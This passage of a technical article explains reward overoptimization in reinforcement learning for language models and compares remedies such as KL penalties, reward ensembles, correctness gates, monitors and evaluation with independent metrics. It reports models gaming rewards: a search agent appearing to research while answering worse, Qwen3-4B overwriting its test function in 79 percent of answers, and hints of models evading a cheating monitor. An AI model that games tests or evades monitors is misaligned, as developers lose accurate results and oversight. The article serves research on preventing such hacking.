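The penalty therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between two outputs by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model writes a decent translation with probability 0.01 and nonsense with probability 0.000001, and the proxy scores the nonsense 1 point higher. At $\beta=0.2$, the nonsense goes from 10,000 times rarer than the translation to 67 times rarer. At $\beta=0.1$, it becomes about twice as common. The penalty keeps the nonsense rarer than the translation only if the nonsense's reward advantage is smaller than $\beta$ times the log of the original odds, here $9.2\beta$. The penalty also holds back good outputs that the reference model rarely writes.

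When two outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from this to study verifiers that accept some wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 6 percent of the time. However small $\beta$ is, one accepted answer in six is still wrong. With a very small $\beta$, almost every answer passes, so the accepted wrong answer's share of all output rises from 6 to 17 percent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that the penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change."

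Real training departs from this ideal because all questions share the same weights. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer for each. Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5 percent, because the verifier rejected that answer on the other 63 problems, and training on them made it less likely on every problem. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16 percent on average, with large differences between seeds. So it makes sense to first fix the verifier errors that match the model's most common mistakes. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

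In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty still has a practical advantage, since nobody has to decide when to stop training.

### Why some recipes leave it out

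*DAPO* drops the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that the penalty mainly keeps the policy near the texts for which a learned reward is reliable. This reason does not apply to a program that checks answers, because it has no training distribution. Leaving out the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recent models trained on rule-based rewards without the penalty, but warn that omitting it is risky with reward models and language-model judges.

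The penalty can also keep training stable, which is still necessary with a perfect verifier. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty also got worse over time on a task with sparse rewards. However, the penalty in that paper penalized drift from the policy that had generated the current batch, so it limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it drifted in total.

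Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing large gradients instead. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. In one run, a small model learned to exploit a language-model judge on school mathematics just as its gradients grew, and the penalty prevented this. It also did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. However, their proof assumes continuous outputs, while text is discrete, and the method would not stop a model from exploiting an error that the reward makes consistently over a wide range of texts.

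### Stopping on a different measure

Early stopping needs a measure that training does not optimize. When researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT reward, they ended up with a model that produced the same hotel review for hundreds of input sentences.

When overoptimization is gradual, the exact moment at which training stops often matters little. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so on the reinforcement learning curve, a run that stops 30 percent too early still achieves about 95 percent of the maximum gain, and one that stops 40 percent too late achieves about 93 percent, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. In a sudden collapse, such as the one in which answers shrank to a few hundred tokens, the model can become useless between two checks.

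Stopping training too soon is also a risk. In Verma's runs, the scores trailed the model's real progress by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a short plateau did not mean that training should stop. On a small test, a checkpoint can also score well by chance. One version of the search agent scored 66.7 percent on about 36 TriviaQA questions, but 55.6 percent on 500.

### Several reward models, or a newer one

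An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree. Suppose three models score a good answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an exploit 0.4, 0.7 and 2.5. The exploit has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0. If the reward is instead the lowest of the three scores, the good answer gets 0.9 and the exploit gets 0.4.

An ensemble of reward models works only if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from raters who favour long answers, they will all overrate length. The title of one study that Aouad and colleagues cite gives its conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also multiply the computation needed to score every rollout.

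Refreshing the reward model addresses the imperfect reward itself. People compare texts that the current policy writes, and a new reward model is trained on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each new model restarts the gold-reward curve from zero distance with the same constants. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages then adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. In the earlier example, one refresh halfway to the peak would raise the gain there from 1.79 to 3.03.

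That is probably optimistic, since the formula predicts unlimited gains from adding refreshes, and they expect it to fail when the stages get too short. Still, collecting new comparisons during training also helped in the GPT-2 summarization experiments, where it fixed many inaccuracies. The main obstacle is the cost of new human judgements.

### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

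Many rewards add terms for qualities such as tidy formatting or few tool calls. Verma's search agent had such a reward, and its training score held steady while it got fewer answers exactly right. The reward started with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. It then added points for basing the answer on retrieved text and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. These terms counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could earn reward by appearing to research carefully. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, but doubling the limit did not prevent another collapse.

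The solution was to multiply the extra terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$r=F_1+g(F_1)\,\times\,\text{extras},\qquad g(F_1)=\frac{F_1}{1+e^{-F_1}}$$

The gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If the extras total +0.4, the gate reduces the reward for a completely wrong answer from 0.4 to 0, while a perfect answer gets 1.29.

The smooth gate is useful because a partly right answer still gets some credit for good behaviour. Verma justifies it partly by saying that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this is a weaker reason because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. When an answer is wrong, the formula switches off the penalties along with the bonuses, so the answer gets the same reward after one search as after ten.

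According to Verma, the gate stopped the hacking, and a run without it did worse. In the final results, the agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 28.2 percent over six question sets, while a published 3-billion-parameter system trained with much larger batches averaged 33.9 percent. Two evaluations of the best version, both with 500 questions per set, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy.

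Another search agent, *LexiHorizon* (2026), uses a similar gate. It adds a bonus for search effort, multiplied by the reward for accuracy. *Plan Before Search* (2026) does the opposite and rewards planning and format only when the answer has no overlap with the correct one. This lets the model learn from failed attempts without changing the reward for better ones. But the extra rewards have to stay small, or a completely wrong answer could score higher than a slightly correct one.

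The two designs suit different stages of training. A gate withholds the reward for behaviour when an attempt fails, so the model rarely receives that reward while it almost never succeeds. Verma therefore recommends supervised training or partial credit first. Once successes are common, rewarding the behaviour of failed attempts is an unnecessary risk.

### Penalties and filters compared

*Steering RL Training*, a 2026 benchmark, compares several ways to suppress a known exploit. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in a setting where it could replace the function that tested its code. It tried this in 0.09 percent of answers before training, and after 200 steps of GRPO it cheated in about 79 percent.

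The researchers then added a monitor that flags cheating and tested two ways of using it. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of each flagged rollout. The other, screening, removes flagged rollouts from the update. They ran each setting three times.

| Method | Monitor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 79% of answers cheat |
| Penalty | Perfect | About 0% |
| Screening | Perfect | 0.9% |
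| Penalty | Perfect, with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 15% on average; 1 of 3 runs learned to cheat |
| Penalty | Probe of the model's internal activity | 0% |
| Screening | Probe of the model's internal activity | 1 of 3 runs learned to cheat |
| Screening | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 2 of 3 runs learned to cheat |

With a perfect monitor, penalties and screening both produced models that were better at programming than those from ordinary training in an environment without the loophole. Penalties suppressed cheating more reliably than screening, but they also punished honest work when the monitor made mistakes. With the same monitor, screening left models about 2 points better at programming than penalties did.

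A penalty can fail because it is too small. The researchers set it equal to the reward for a correct solution. If that reward is 1 and the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, a cheating answer receives $1-0.9=0.1$ on average, while an honest failure receives −0.1 because the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of them. Cheating therefore still gets a higher average reward than failing honestly, unless the penalty exceeds 1.25. Screening fails when the monitor flags too many rollouts, because few remain and any cheating answer among them has a large influence on the update.

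The monitor also becomes part of what training optimizes. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one run, answers grew much longer, and the monitor was worse at spotting cheating in long answers. With so few runs, this is only a hint that models learn to evade monitors.

The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the exploit and the developer removes that permission afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate cheating with the permission. Results varied widely, and some models still cheated almost all the time. The prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced programming ability the most.

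### When is reinforcement learning worth the trouble?

Reranking is a simpler way to use a score. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't destabilize the model, and developers can change or abandon the score at any time. However, every answer requires generating $n$ candidates, and reranking only helps if at least one of them is good.

Reranking can also select outputs that exploit a flawed score. Gao and colleagues asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 candidate answers, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, though that sentence had a much lower gold reward. Reranking leaves the model itself unchanged, however, so a bad selection does not affect its answers to later prompts.

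Fine-tuning on the best-scored samples, as He and colleagues did with their QE reward, makes the improvement permanent, along with any error that the reward scores highly. Liu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning when they tested WALAR, their combined reward for translation. They fine-tuned on the best of 32 translations of each sentence. The BLEU, xCOMET and MetricX columns show the same model's scores before and after each kind of training, and higher is better in all three.

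| Training of LLaMAX3-8B | BLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Fine-tuning on selected samples | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

Fine-tuning achieved 70 percent of reinforcement learning's gain in BLEU but only 36 percent of its gain in MetricX and xCOMET. MetricX was part of the reward, and xCOMET is also a neural metric, so reinforcement learning's larger lead on these two may be partly due to inflated scores. BLEU may also miss real improvements. The human judges compared only the original model and the one trained with reinforcement learning, so their judgments can't show which explanation is right.

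Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor rollouts. It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the reward becomes $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimizes

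$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Direct alignment looks like ordinary supervised training, but any bias in the preferences, such as a liking for long answers, still reaches the model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods overoptimize too. GPT-4's preference for the trained model's answers followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, although a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in GPT-4's preference.

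A clear advantage of reinforcement learning over a single round of selection or a fixed set of preferences is that it scores new outputs as the model changes. This lets improvements build on one another, but errors can build up in the same way. Reinforcement learning is most likely to be worthwhile when the score is hard to exploit, the model already succeeds sometimes, and generating many candidates for every user would take too much computation. Before training, reranking can test the reward with little computation. If a human reader finds the highest-scoring of 16 candidates no better than a random one, training on that reward is unlikely to help. A good result is encouraging but not conclusive, because training can shift the model's outputs much further than reranking does.

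### Judging the result with something else

A score used for training overstates the improvement even if the model has found no exploit. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus independent noise of the same size. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs will score about 3.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above average. Scoring that output again with the same metric repeats the error. A second metric with unrelated errors estimates the output's advantage correctly on average.

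Liu and colleagues cite research showing that when a metric guides the choice of translations, scores from the same or related metrics agree less well with human judgements. To check WALAR, they also had Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the reward, rate the translations. The average rating rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Their BLEU results are slightly less independent than they look, since they also used BLEU to help choose the weight of the word-matching bonus.

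The final test needs questions that were not used to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, and preferably human judges who did not supply the training preferences. The trained model and its starting point also have to run under the same conditions, ideally more than one set of them. Verma found that a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its starting point by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely token, but lost by 23.6 points when both could reason before answering.
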